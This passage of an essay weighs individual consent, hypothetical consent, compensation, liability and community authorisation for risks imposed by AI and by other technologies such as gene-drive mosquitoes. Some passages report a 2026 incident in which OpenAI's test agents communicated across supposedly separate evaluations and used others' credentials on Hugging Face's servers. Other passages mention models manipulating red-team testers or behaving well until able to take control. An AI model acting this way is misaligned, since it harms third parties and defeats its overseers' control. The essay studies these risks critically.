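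This makes the argument depend on Yampolskiy's claim about control, which is its most contested part. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every method people will ever think of. Yampolskiy believes he can defend such a claim, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were nothing like that, and OpenAI did eventually shut down the evaluation. But the incident supports a narrower point Yampolskiy makes in The Great Simplification. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether it was safe to release, but a capable system can be dangerous during the test itself. Consent before release would come too late for the people the test puts at risk.

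Consent is also invalid if the researcher knows of a danger and conceals it. A researcher who doesn't know the dangers either can at least say so, and the consent form could include that admission. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, as Häggström quotes it, stated that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself and gathering resources, but that fully characterising these risks would take further research.

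But some ignorance is avoidable. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026, its leaders did not understand that agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating. If the company had asked Hugging Face for permission that morning, even an honest description of the test would have left this out, and Hugging Face would have agreed to a smaller risk than it faced. OpenAI might have found out by waiting and investigating. A person can reasonably accept that nobody knows something, but it is less clear that she has accepted a danger the researcher could have discovered with another week's work, unless he told her he had not looked.

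Even if nobody could validly consent to a superintelligence, that alone would not show that building one is wrong. Doctors test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who can't consent either, but those patients may benefit from the treatment and can't wait. Yampolskiy thinks humanity can wait, because narrow systems that humans can control could provide the economic and scientific benefits, including cures for specific diseases. In The Great Simplification, he therefore calls for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. If he is wrong about what narrow systems can do, a ban would give up more benefits than he assumes, and the comparison with emergency medicine would be closer.

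### Where individuals can still consent

Hansson's objections concern large groups. He accepted that informed consent might work between a company and its customers or employees. The company can identify these people, and each can refuse without deciding for everyone else. Spruit and colleagues examine these two relationships for nanomaterials. They argue that whether a person's consent is valid depends partly on her relationship with whoever imposes the risk, because that relationship affects how freely she can reflect on her choice. They look at how much she depends on the other party, how close the two are and whether their interests coincide.

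A worker who handles nanomaterials usually knows her employer and can ask questions every day. In most Western countries, the employer is also legally responsible for her safety. But she depends on the employer for information and working conditions, and she may accept dangers she would otherwise refuse, out of loyalty or to keep a valuable job. A consumer can more easily refuse a product, unless one producer dominates the market. But the producer seldom meets the consumer, can't check that she understood the label, and has no duty to tell her about a rival's safer product.

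Workers therefore mainly need protection from pressure, while consumers mainly need better information. Spruit and colleagues base this on research about consent in medicine and social science and on general descriptions of workplaces and markets. They did not measure how workers or consumers decide about nanomaterials, so their analysis shows what could go wrong with consent but not how often it does.

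Red-team staff, whom developers pay to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, are in much the same position as the workers. They know the product well, but they depend on the developer for their pay, and some may own shares in the company. They may also have to read disturbing material or spend hours with a model that tries to manipulate them. Häggström thinks it would be reckless to assume that testers are immune to a very persuasive model. A tester whom the model has persuaded is also badly placed to judge whether to continue. Her consent would be worth more if she could decline a task without losing pay and if someone outside the team checked on her regularly. Even then, she could not consent on behalf of anyone else, such as the hospital supplier whose servers the model might reach.

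A company that agrees to let a developer's agents attack its network comes closer to the ideal. It can take legal advice, limit the attack to certain machines and hours, and insist on a way to stop it. It is less free to refuse if its own products run on the developer's models. It also can't consent on behalf of everyone whose data it holds. If it holds patients' records, for example, it would have to remove them from the machines or ask the patients for consent.

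The same limit applies to companies and volunteers who run online platforms. Hugging Face could have let OpenAI's agents attack its own servers and code, but it could not have authorised them to use its customers' accounts on other services. If the moderators of r/ChangeMyView had approved the Zurich experiment, their approval would have covered the forum but would not have counted as any poster's informed consent to profiling.

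Persuasion research can meet a higher standard than the Zurich team did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which some participants talked to a model that might tell them falsehoods. All participants first gave informed consent on a form warning that information in the study might be inaccurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI. Those deliberately exposed to potentially false claims also went through a structured correction before they left. The models could still persuade people under these conditions.

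Researchers can therefore still study persuasion by AI with disclosure, though volunteers who have read a warning can't stand in for people who, like the Reddit users, don't suspect a machine. For some questions, researchers can delay part of the disclosure. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants knew they had joined a research project on attitudes to information and AI, but learned only at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive. Unlike the Reddit users, they had agreed to take part in a study, but they had less chance than the volunteers in the 2026 studies to refuse the deception. The correction in the 2026 studies also protects people outside the experiment, since a participant who left believing a conspiracy theory might have passed it on to friends.

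Researchers don't always seek consent where they easily could, or at least don't report it. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed physical tests of methods for fooling machine-learning systems, such as a T-shirt with a pattern designed to confuse image recognition. The tests involved few people, who would have been easy to ask, but none of the studies discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and most did not blur participants' faces. Only one study, which involved pointing infrared lights at someone's face, considered possible harm. The researchers explained that they had not recruited many volunteers because of the medical risks.

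All these arrangements cover only people who deal with a developer or researcher. They do not cover a pensioner whom a fraudster phones, or the people who would die in the catastrophe that Häggström fears. He concludes that the medical notion of informed consent is poorly suited to engineering projects that affect whole societies, but he denies that AI companies may therefore go ahead without asking anyone. He believes they need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population, partly because AI would disrupt work and the rest of society even without a catastrophe. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. His proposal would remove the individual veto that makes individual consent unworkable, but people who were outvoted would still bear the risk.

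## Implied consent, hypothetical consent and compensation

A company that can't ask eight billion people for permission may still claim that they agreed by using its products, that they would agree if asked, or that it will pay for any harm. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2015) examines versions of the first two claims. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. Like the most dangerous AI, it could affect people who can't opt out.

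Wong distinguishes three models of consent. Explicit consent is the kind a patient gives before an operation. It seems practically impossible for geoengineering, partly because some of the people affected do not exist yet. Implied consent is inferred from what people have done in a similar situation, so someone has to decide that the situations are similar. Hypothetical consent rests on what people would agree to under specified conditions. Wong thinks it is perhaps the easiest model to apply because it does not require getting anyone's actual consent, but for the same reason it is unclear why it should bind people.

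Wong endorses none of the three, and argues that the choice depends on what political order one thinks is ideal. Someone who believes that citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while hypothetical consent to institutions may satisfy someone who would leave decisions to elected representatives. So critics who call geoengineering undemocratic because people can't decide on it directly are assuming one disputed model of democracy. This is a fair warning to the critics, but it is little help to an AI company, because the public doesn't elect AI companies under either model of democracy.

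### Using a product as consent to its risks

Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch in 2022. Defenders of AI companies sometimes treat such popularity as a kind of permission, because people who objected to the technology would presumably not use it.

Conduct can express consent. A man who rolls up his sleeve for a nurse with a syringe has agreed to an injection, because they both understand the gesture, he knows what is about to happen, and he could have refused. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has accepted the risk of a bad letter, at least if she knows that chatbots make mistakes. But she has not expressed any view about the company's security tests or its next training run.

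Her use of the chatbot can't commit anyone else either. A pensioner who has never used one may still get a call from a fraudster using an AI-generated voice, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests that reached its servers. Even if every user had consented to everything the companies do, the pensioner and Hugging Face would not have.

Users also haven't agreed to a product's successors. Their subscriptions may help to pay for a more dangerous model, but a passenger who buys a train ticket doesn't authorise the railway to lay a new line through her neighbour's garden. She may not want the line either, just as someone can value a translation tool and oppose building a system that outperforms people at everything.

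Implied consent also depends on how hard it is to refuse. David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Giving up AI is seldom that drastic, but an employee whose colleagues all work faster with it may feel she has little choice. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes a similar problem with smartphones, since people who give them up for privacy lose some contact with their community.

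The argument from use is even weaker for AI than for smartphones. A person who gives up her phone at least stops it from tracking her, but a person who gives up chatbots remains just as exposed to fraud, to tests that go wrong and to any catastrophe. If nothing she can do would count as refusing those risks, it is hard to see how carrying on as before could count as accepting them.

Wong discusses a more sophisticated version of implied consent. It infers that people would accept a new risk because they already accept one of similar size, such as the risk of driving, rather than treating their use of a technology as agreement to that technology's own risks. Wong objects that this inference requires an objective measure by which the two risks are equal, and that nobody knows the probabilities for geoengineering. The inference also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and carry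 over from markets to other parts of life, and it would in effect let whoever measures the risks decide for everyone.

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who pioneered the method in 1969, concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times larger from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. If he was right, a person's willingness to drive is weak evidence that she would let a stranger run a test that might harm her.

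Mass use is still some evidence that many people benefit from AI. This matters if, as Hansson holds, a risk is acceptable only when the people exposed to it gain from the whole arrangement. A developer could reasonably cite its millions of users to show that its product is worth having, but not to show that anyone has given it permission to endanger people.

### What people would agree to

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim can say that the patient would have agreed. This is persuasive because the patient would very probably want to live and can't be asked. The same argument is less persuasive when a developer makes it about the public, because members of the public can be asked.

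The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Wong cites, doubted that a hypothetical agreement binds anyone. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the man would have agreed on Monday. If the sale would be fair, that is a reason to make it, but the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Wong raises the possibility that hypothetical consent is therefore redundant, since one could appeal directly to the values that make the imagined agreement reasonable.

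Contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon developed, largely incorporates this point. Under contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and it is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether an act is justifiable depends on the reasons people have, not on what they would say in a survey, because someone who objects may be unreasonable and someone who agrees may be too timid to complain.

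Contractualism also differs from adding up benefits and harms, because only individuals can object and they can't pool their objections. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people would be spared. This is attractive for bystanders, because a company can't justify ruining one of them by pointing to a small convenience for millions of customers.

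The theory becomes harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or by how people can be expected to fare once the outcome is known (the ex post view). Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, and Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) criticises it.

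A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others. If doctors use the riskier vaccine, they should expect about 1,000 children to die.

On the ex ante view, the doctors should still use the riskier vaccine. Suppose that full health is worth 10 points to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 points for certain, while the riskier one gives her an expected 9.99. A parent who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine, and so would every other child's parent. If Ann then dies, the doctors can still say that they did what was best for her on the information they had.

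On the ex post view, the doctors should use the paralysing vaccine. They don't know which children will die from the riskier one, but they know that some will, and the objection of a child who dies is stronger than that of a child who loses the use of a leg. Scanlon originally took this view, but according to Rüger he has since changed his position and credited the change to an early version of Frick's article.

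Endörfer shows why many contractualists find the ex post view too strict. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes, and with enough flights one will severely injure somebody on the ground. On the ex post view, that person's objection outweighs any single passenger's interest in travelling by air, so aviation would have to stop. Barbara Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more broadly that many of the principles proposed to avoid adding up harms are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at risk.

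Rüger similarly argues that the ex ante view involves hidden aggregation. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes, which will crack and permanently disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement reduces a life from 10 points to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both views require him to save her.

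Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. A shot at that box gives every hostage an expected 9.62 points, and shots at the other boxes give 9.52. The ex ante view therefore favours killing one person to spare 25 a fairly minor injury. On the same figures, the two options would be equal with 21 hostages, and with fewer the ex ante view would favour protecting the person in the ordinary box. Rüger objects that increasing the number of people disfigured does not make the injury worse for any of them.

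Frick has a reasonable answer, which he calls counting the numbers without aggregating. Every hostage who cared only about her own prospects would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, so the choice doesn't sacrifice anyone's interests, as far as she could judge them, for the sake of a better total. But this answer depends heavily on ignorance about who is in the ordinary box. Once the bystander learns that it is Zeta, Zeta has a much stronger claim than anyone else.

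If victims have stronger claims once a developer knows who they are, the developer has a reason not to find out. Frick limits this incentive by excusing ignorance only when finding out would cost more than one could justifiably be expected to spend. OpenAI would have struggled to use this excuse in July 2026, because its logs already showed agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

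### One in a million for everyone

The two views have sharply different implications when the risk covers the whole world. Suppose a company wants to release a model that will slightly improve everyone's life but expose each of the eight billion people alive to a one-in-a-million risk of death.

If the risk comes from separate frauds, medical mistakes and accidents, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die, whereas a single catastrophe probably won't happen but could kill everyone.

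On the ex ante view, the two releases are equivalent. On Rüger's scale, where a healthy life is worth 10 points, the risk lowers each person's expected score by 0.00001 of a point (10 divided by a million), however the deaths are distributed. If the model improves each person's life by more than that, the company may release it in both cases. The company can truthfully tell each person that the release was a good bet for her.

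The ex post view forbids the release that causes separate deaths, because someone will certainly die and that person's objection is far stronger than anyone's interest in a slightly better life. The release might be allowed if the model also saved people who would otherwise die, since they could object just as strongly to withholding it. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such ties, so a release that killed 8,000 people and saved 80,000 could be permissible.

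In the catastrophe case, it is very likely that nobody will die, so the company cannot expect to face a victim's objection. Endörfer explains that even the ex post view may discount a harm for its improbability when nobody can be expected to suffer it. With a full discount, the objection shrinks to the same 0.00001 of a point as before. The ex post view, although stricter, would then forbid a release that kills one person in a million and permit one that might kill everybody.

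Whether the ex post view really implies this depends on what makes a harm foreseeable. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people runs a risk of roughly one in *n*, and restates this as a near-certainty that at least one person will suffer. The case of the chemical dumped upstream of a million people passes the first test but not the second, since the chance that at least one of them would suffer was only about 63 per cent. The catastrophe easily passes the first test, because the risk to each person is 8,000 times larger than one in eight billion, but it clearly fails the second, because it is very unlikely that anyone will die. The second test fits the reasoning behind the ex post view better, since that view depends on having grounds to believe that there will be a victim.

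Most people would consider extinction the worse of the two dangers, but neither view gives that judgement much support. Each person can object only to losing her own life, and she loses no more if everyone else dies too, except whatever she cared about that would have outlived her. The comparison leaves out unborn generations and the end of human culture. A contractualist could count these as reasons of another kind, because Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to each other. But then those reasons, rather than people's hypothetical agreement, would explain most of why extinction is so bad.

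The views also have trouble with larger probabilities, such as the 2 per cent that Aaronson has suggested for the race to build generative AI. On the same scale, each person loses 0.2 of a point, so a healthy young person with little to gain from AI has a serious objection. But if releasing the model were certain to cure one dying patient, he would gain about 9.8 points. If we may not add the other people's objections together, his claim is the strongest, and the ex ante view would favour risking everyone's life to save his.

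A contractualist could answer that the company creates the danger to everyone else but did not cause the patient's illness, and that people have a stronger claim not to be endangered than to be rescued. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from comparing people's prospects, so the ex ante view would need a separate argument for it.

Frick concedes that a related case is a problem for the ex ante view. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 1,000 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent and saving about 20 lives. The ex ante view favours rescuing Jones, because nobody else has as strong a claim. Frick thinks this goes too far, and would add a separate principle about overall well-being for such cases. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post view could do the same,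 and that a theory is not worth much if it needs another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

The philosopher Tomi Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views. He argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than the certainty of the same harm to a few. Eight billion people's objections to a 2 per cent risk could then outweigh the patient's claim. Combining objections this way seems necessary for any sensible judgement about catastrophic risks from AI, but it also lets a company count the combined benefits to its customers if those benefits are serious enough.

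### Paying the victims

Compensation does not depend on anyone having agreed to the risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a scheme in which a person may do something risky without permission if he compensates the people it actually harms. Full compensation leaves a victim no worse off than if the accident had never happened. For example, a driver who damages a parked car pays for the repair and for a hire car in the meantime.

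Nozick pointed out that compensating only the people who are injured ignores everyone else's fear. If people knew that others could break their arms as long as they paid compensation, they would live in fear, and the many whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for it. He also noted that full compensation gives the whole advantage to the person who imposes the harm. If a developer had to ask a company before attacking its servers, the company could demand a share of what the developer hoped to gain, but if the developer can attack first and pay later, the company gets only the cost of its repairs.

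Nozick thought that compensation could also be owed to people who are forbidden to take risks. If a society forbids someone to do an ordinary thing because it might endanger others, such as forbidding a person with epilepsy to drive, it must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. A developer whom the state forbids to test a system that can break into other companies' servers has a weaker claim. Driving is part of ordinary life, so losing it puts a person at a disadvantage compared with everyone else, whereas testing such a system is not an ordinary activity that everyone else remains free to pursue.

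The two kinds of contractualism also differ on compensation. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. According to Endörfer, the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb should be compensated for the arm, only for the risk he faced, discounted by how improbable the injury was. He calls this result callous.

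If the loss of an arm is valued at a million dollars, the discounted amount is one dollar. Paying a dollar to each of the ten million people would cost the airlines $10 million, the same as paying a million dollars to each of the ten people debris is expected to injure. A defender of the ex ante view could reply that everyone under the flight path would choose the second arrangement beforehand, since a dollar makes no difference to them and a million dollars would greatly help someone who had lost an arm. This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes Jeb's compensation depend on what people would want from insurance rather than on his having lost an arm for other people's convenience.

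Jeb's situation resembles that of a pensioner who doesn't use AI and loses her savings to a fraudster who does. She bears part of the cost of a technology that benefits other people. Endörfer thinks such cases require something like Yunmeng Cai's principle, which allows people to impose a risk only if victims are guaranteed enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm. Under that principle, a developer would need to set aside money to compensate victims before the release.

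Nozick's scheme works badly for several of the harms that AI might cause. Money can't make a dead person as well off as before, although it can support her children. A fraud victim who can't tell which model the thief used doesn't know whom to ask for compensation. And some losses exceed anything a company could pay. If a life is worth $10 million, 8,000 deaths would cost $80 billion, which might bankrupt all but the largest developers. The deaths of all eight billion people would leave nobody to compensate, and the loss would come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year.

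### Liability and insurance for AI

Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. A developer that expects to pay for every accident will spend money on isolating its tests as long as this costs less than the accidents it prevents. But it has no such reason to prevent a disaster so large that it could never pay for the damage, because bankruptcy limits its losses. In the example of the eight billion, the expected damage is $80 billion whether the deaths are separate or simultaneous. The developer faces real claims if the deaths are separate. But if everyone would die at once, there will almost certainly be no deaths to pay for, and if the disaster did happen, no court would be left to award damages.

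The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for such risks in advance, through lawsuits over accidents small enough for courts to handle. When an AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on how likely the catastrophe was. Weil would also have courts treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove negligence, and require developers to carry insurance.

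Suppose a type of test has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, those deaths would cost $10 trillion, so the risk of them adds $10 million to the expected cost of each test. Since only one test in 100 leads to a claim, the court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the developer to bear the whole expected cost. A large company could pay that, and it would have a strong incentive to make its tests safer before the first accident.

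If the test could kill everyone, the same calculation gives $8 trillion, which no company could pay. So the proposal works better for disasters that kill thousands or millions than for extinction. It also depends on large risks causing small accidents first, and an AI system that behaved well until it could take control would cause no such accidents for the courts to judge.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and in the first calculation they are 100 times the compensation. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The specialists whom Häggström and others cite already disagree about this probability by a factor of more than ten, and each side in a lawsuit would hire its own experts.

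Compulsory insurance would move part of that judgement to companies that lose money when they get it wrong. Unlike a court, an insurer could act before anyone was hurt. It could inspect a developer's precautions before a test, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurers depend on pooling independent risks. They could plan quite accurately for 8,000 separate deaths, but a single catastrophe would ruin every insurer that had covered it. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it limited what operators would have to pay after an accident. Operators must now buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if a reactor fails. The same arrangement for AI would guarantee victims some money, but the limit on liability would leave the rest of the loss with people who never agreed to the risk.

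As of October 2026, the law gives bystanders only part of what these proposals would. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so its maker must pay for harm caused by defects even if the maker wasn't negligent. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, which may leave the victims of some open-weight releases without a claim. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

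California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, allows the state to fine developers that break its safety and reporting rules, but the fines do not go to victims. Across most of the United States, a bystander would have to sue under ordinary negligence law and show that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. Hugging Face could point to the warnings that OpenAI received in May and June. A pensioner who lost her savings would have to find out which model the fraudster had used, then persuade a court that its developer should pay for a crime someone else chose to commit.

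## Community authorisation

Under community authorisation, the people exposed to a risk would decide as a group whether to accept it. Compensation leaves that decision with the company that imposes the risk. The group could stop a project by refusing, but one person could not do so alone, as they could if everyone's consent were required, because the others could outvote them.

Suppose a company wants to test AI-driven delivery robots on a town's pavements. It could inform the residents by putting up posters. It could consult them by holding a meeting, listening to complaints from wheelchair users and perhaps lowering the robots' top speed. Or it could ask the town council to vote on the test, and not run it if the council said no. The residents authorise the test only if the company does the last of these.

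### Rules that stop at consultation

Under 21 CFR 50.24, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets researchers test emergency treatments without consent when patients are unconscious and there is no time to find a relative. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer a prospect of direct benefit to the patients. Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where they will run the study and find patients. They must publicise the study's plans and risks before it starts and its results after it ends.

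The community can't veto the study, though. According to Steel, the FDA describes consultation as a way to inform communities and collect views that deserve consideration, but nobody has to follow those views. In one trial of a blood substitute, residents who objected could wear a bracelet so that ambulance crews would leave them out. This protected people who had heard of the trial, and it worked because the researchers treated patients one at a time. People couldn't opt out in the same way from harm that an AI agent might cause if it escaped from a test.

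The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes guidelines for health research worldwide, recommends community engagement for research in general. It tells researchers to respect local culture, but also to reject conditions that would compromise a study's scientific value. If researchers and the community can't agree, CIOMS says only that "it is important to specify in advance who will have the final say" (quoted by Steel), without saying who that should be.

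CIOMS has a sensible reason for this limit. If residents could insist that every patient get the new drug, the trial might not show whether it was better than the old one, and the volunteers would have taken their risks for nothing. That is only a reason not to let a community redesign a study, so a community could still have the power to refuse it.

Consultations can also leave out the bystanders or the questions they care about. Researchers in Melbourne wanted to infect volunteers' throats with gonorrhoea to test treatments and vaccines. They planned to take only men who don't have sex with women, because the infection can do lasting damage to a woman's reproductive health. *Exploring community and expert perceptions* (Williams, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) describes their consultation with ten experts and 22 men who might have volunteered. This was a good way to find out whether volunteers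 would come forward, but the community members they consulted did not include the women whom the precautions were meant to protect. The European Food Safety Authority invites comments on its assessments of genetically modified insects, but according to *Public engagement pathways for emerging GM insect technologies*, it asks for technical information and treats disagreements about values as out of scope.

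### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than most communities to a say that goes beyond consultation. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises the principle of free, prior and informed consent. According to *Principles for ethical research in the Himalayas*, this means that a community must decide without coercion or manipulation, before the research begins, and with accessible information about its goals, methods, risks and benefits. The consent is collective and rests on a people's right to govern itself. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the principle gives a community a veto.

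Governments have applied the principle cautiously to gene drives. An engineered gene drive passes an inserted gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. If mosquitoes carrying a gene drive were released in one valley, they could change the mosquito population in the next. In 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted an expert group's conclusion that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted" before releases that could affect Indigenous peoples' and local communities' knowledge, livelihoods or use of land and water.

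Another passage of the decision, quoted in Intellectual Property Watch (2018), says that the consent or "approval and involvement" of these communities should be "sought or obtained" where appropriate, in accordance with national circumstances and legislation. Because of the word "or" in "sought or obtained", a government that sought consent, was refused and released the insects anyway could argue that it had complied, although it would only have consulted the communities. Campaigners who had wanted a moratorium on gene drives nevertheless praised the decision as a landmark.

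The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) has since asked governments to respect free, prior and informed consent for engineered microbes and corals as well. It points out that many wild species are sacred to Indigenous peoples, who could therefore suffer a loss that a toxicologist would not measure. At their 2026 conference in Yerevan, the convention's parties adopted both a further decision on synthetic biology and rules of operation for a permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. Such a body gives governments useful advice, but it can't refuse a release on a community's behalf.

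Indigenous peoples base their claim to community authorisation on their own institutions, their ties to particular land and a history of other people making decisions for them. Other communities, such as an internet forum or a city, need a different argument.

### The case for letting communities decide

Steel quotes David Buchanan, who writes on public health ethics, as arguing that just as researchers may never treat a person merely as a means to an end, communities should have a "collective right to decide" whether to take part in research. This analogy with individual consent is imperfect, because a community that refuses also stops members who wanted to take part, and one that agrees to the research exposes members who voted against it to its risks.

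Carolyn Neuhaus, a bioethicist, has a better argument, which applies to projects that release modified animals. Mosquitoes fly between properties, so a release affects everyone in a neighbourhood, including people who object, and one decision has to cover them all. Neuhaus thinks the residents should make it after deliberating together, because they would otherwise have no control over what happens "in their backyards, to their pets, and on their children's playgrounds", as Steel quotes her. She accepts that the result will override some people's wishes. A decision by the company or a distant regulator would do so too, without giving the residents a vote.

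The World Health Organization (WHO) reached a similar position on modified mosquitoes. It does not expect researchers to get each resident's consent for an open release, unless they also collect samples or data from people, but it calls for "community authorisation". It did not specify how a community gives this. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop where researchers and other specialists, many of them from African institutions, tried to work that out. The participants preferred the term "community agreement", which they defined as permission for research on negotiated terms, "with all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval". Despite the word "all", they can't have meant to bring back the individual veto, because they also discussed how to treat people who still object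 after an agreement.

Support for letting communities refuse research extends beyond research on insects. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* calls local acceptance "arguably a necessary condition" for deliberately infecting volunteers in a community.

### Where a community ends

Steel argues that a defender of community authorisation must choose between two views of it. On the first, the community's permission is a way of collecting each bystander's consent, so it has to be unanimous, which no town will ever be. On the second, the right to decide belongs to the community as a whole, so a majority may be enough, but someone has to say who belongs to it.

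Steel illustrates the difficulty with a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic, doxycycline, to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The participants had consented, but the trial could also affect gay men who never joined it, by changing how common the infections were, how many bacteria resisted the drug and whether people used condoms. It therefore seems reasonable to give gay men in France a say. The same reasoning would also give a say to the rest of France and to later patients elsewhere, because resistant bacteria don't stay within one group and a successful trial leads to trials in others. He sees no natural stopping point short of nearly everyone alive or yet to be born. Partly for this reason, he holds that research which follows the law of a democratic state normally already has its community's permission.

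He is right that no boundary includes everyone affected and excludes everyone else. But a rough boundary can still be useful if the risk falls steeply near it. Suppose a test exposes each of a town's 10,000 residents to a one-in-10,000 chance of injury, and each of a million people farther away to a one-in-100-million chance. The expected number of injuries is one in the town and 0.01 outside it, so the residents bear 99 per cent of the risk, and letting them decide does little injustice to the others. If a release exposes everyone on Earth equally, a town of that size bears about one 800,000th of the risk, so its approval means almost nothing.

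Thizy and colleagues suggest that the people concerned should help decide who counts as part of the community and should choose their own representatives. This is slightly circular, since researchers must already have some idea who is concerned before they can ask them. It is still better than letting researchers decide alone, because they could define the community to get the answer they wanted.

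### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

After dengue fever broke out in Key West in 2009, the Florida Keys mosquito control district approached Oxitec, a company that had modified male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes so that their offspring died young. Males don't bite, and trials in Brazil and the Cayman Islands had reduced mosquito populations by more than 90 per cent. The district held public meetings and polled residents about a trial in Key Haven, a small community near Key West.

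Resnik (2024) recounts in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* that early polls found most residents in favour of the trial, but opinion turned after environmental groups campaigned against it. A petition to the FDA collected 165,000 signatures, about twice the population of Monroe County, which covers the Keys, so many signatories must have lived elsewhere. The FDA allowed the trial in 2016. In two non-binding referendums that November, about 58 per cent of voters in the county supported a trial there, while about 65 per cent of voters in Key Haven opposed one in their neighbourhood.

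The district and Oxitec gave up the Key Haven site and looked for others. They began releasing mosquitoes in 2021 on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. A year later, Oxitec reported that no females that inherited the lethal gene had reached adulthood, but the trial was too small to show whether the method reduced disease.

The two votes illustrate Steel's objection, because the answer depended on where one drew the boundary of the community. The wider county could gain from mosquito control while Key Haven bore most of any risk from the trial, so there was good reason to give the neighbourhood's vote more weight. But people on the three other islands had no neighbourhood vote of their own. Oxitec had also replaced its mosquito with a newer strain whose male offspring survive, so even the county's 2016 vote had been on a different insect. AI developers replace their models far more often,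 and a community's approval of a test of one model should not count as approval of the next.

Resnik thinks one could defend the episode as a model of fair democratic decision-making, since people could vote and petition, and Key Haven escaped a risk it had rejected. He also reports serious criticisms. Three federal agencies claimed responsibility for the mosquitoes in turn. It is unclear what the FDA did with the 2,649 comments it received. The district mostly told residents about the science and did little to start a conversation. In Key West, where the district had first proposed a release, only half of the people surveyed knew about the proposal despite outreach and media coverage, and half of those supported it (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015, *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes*).

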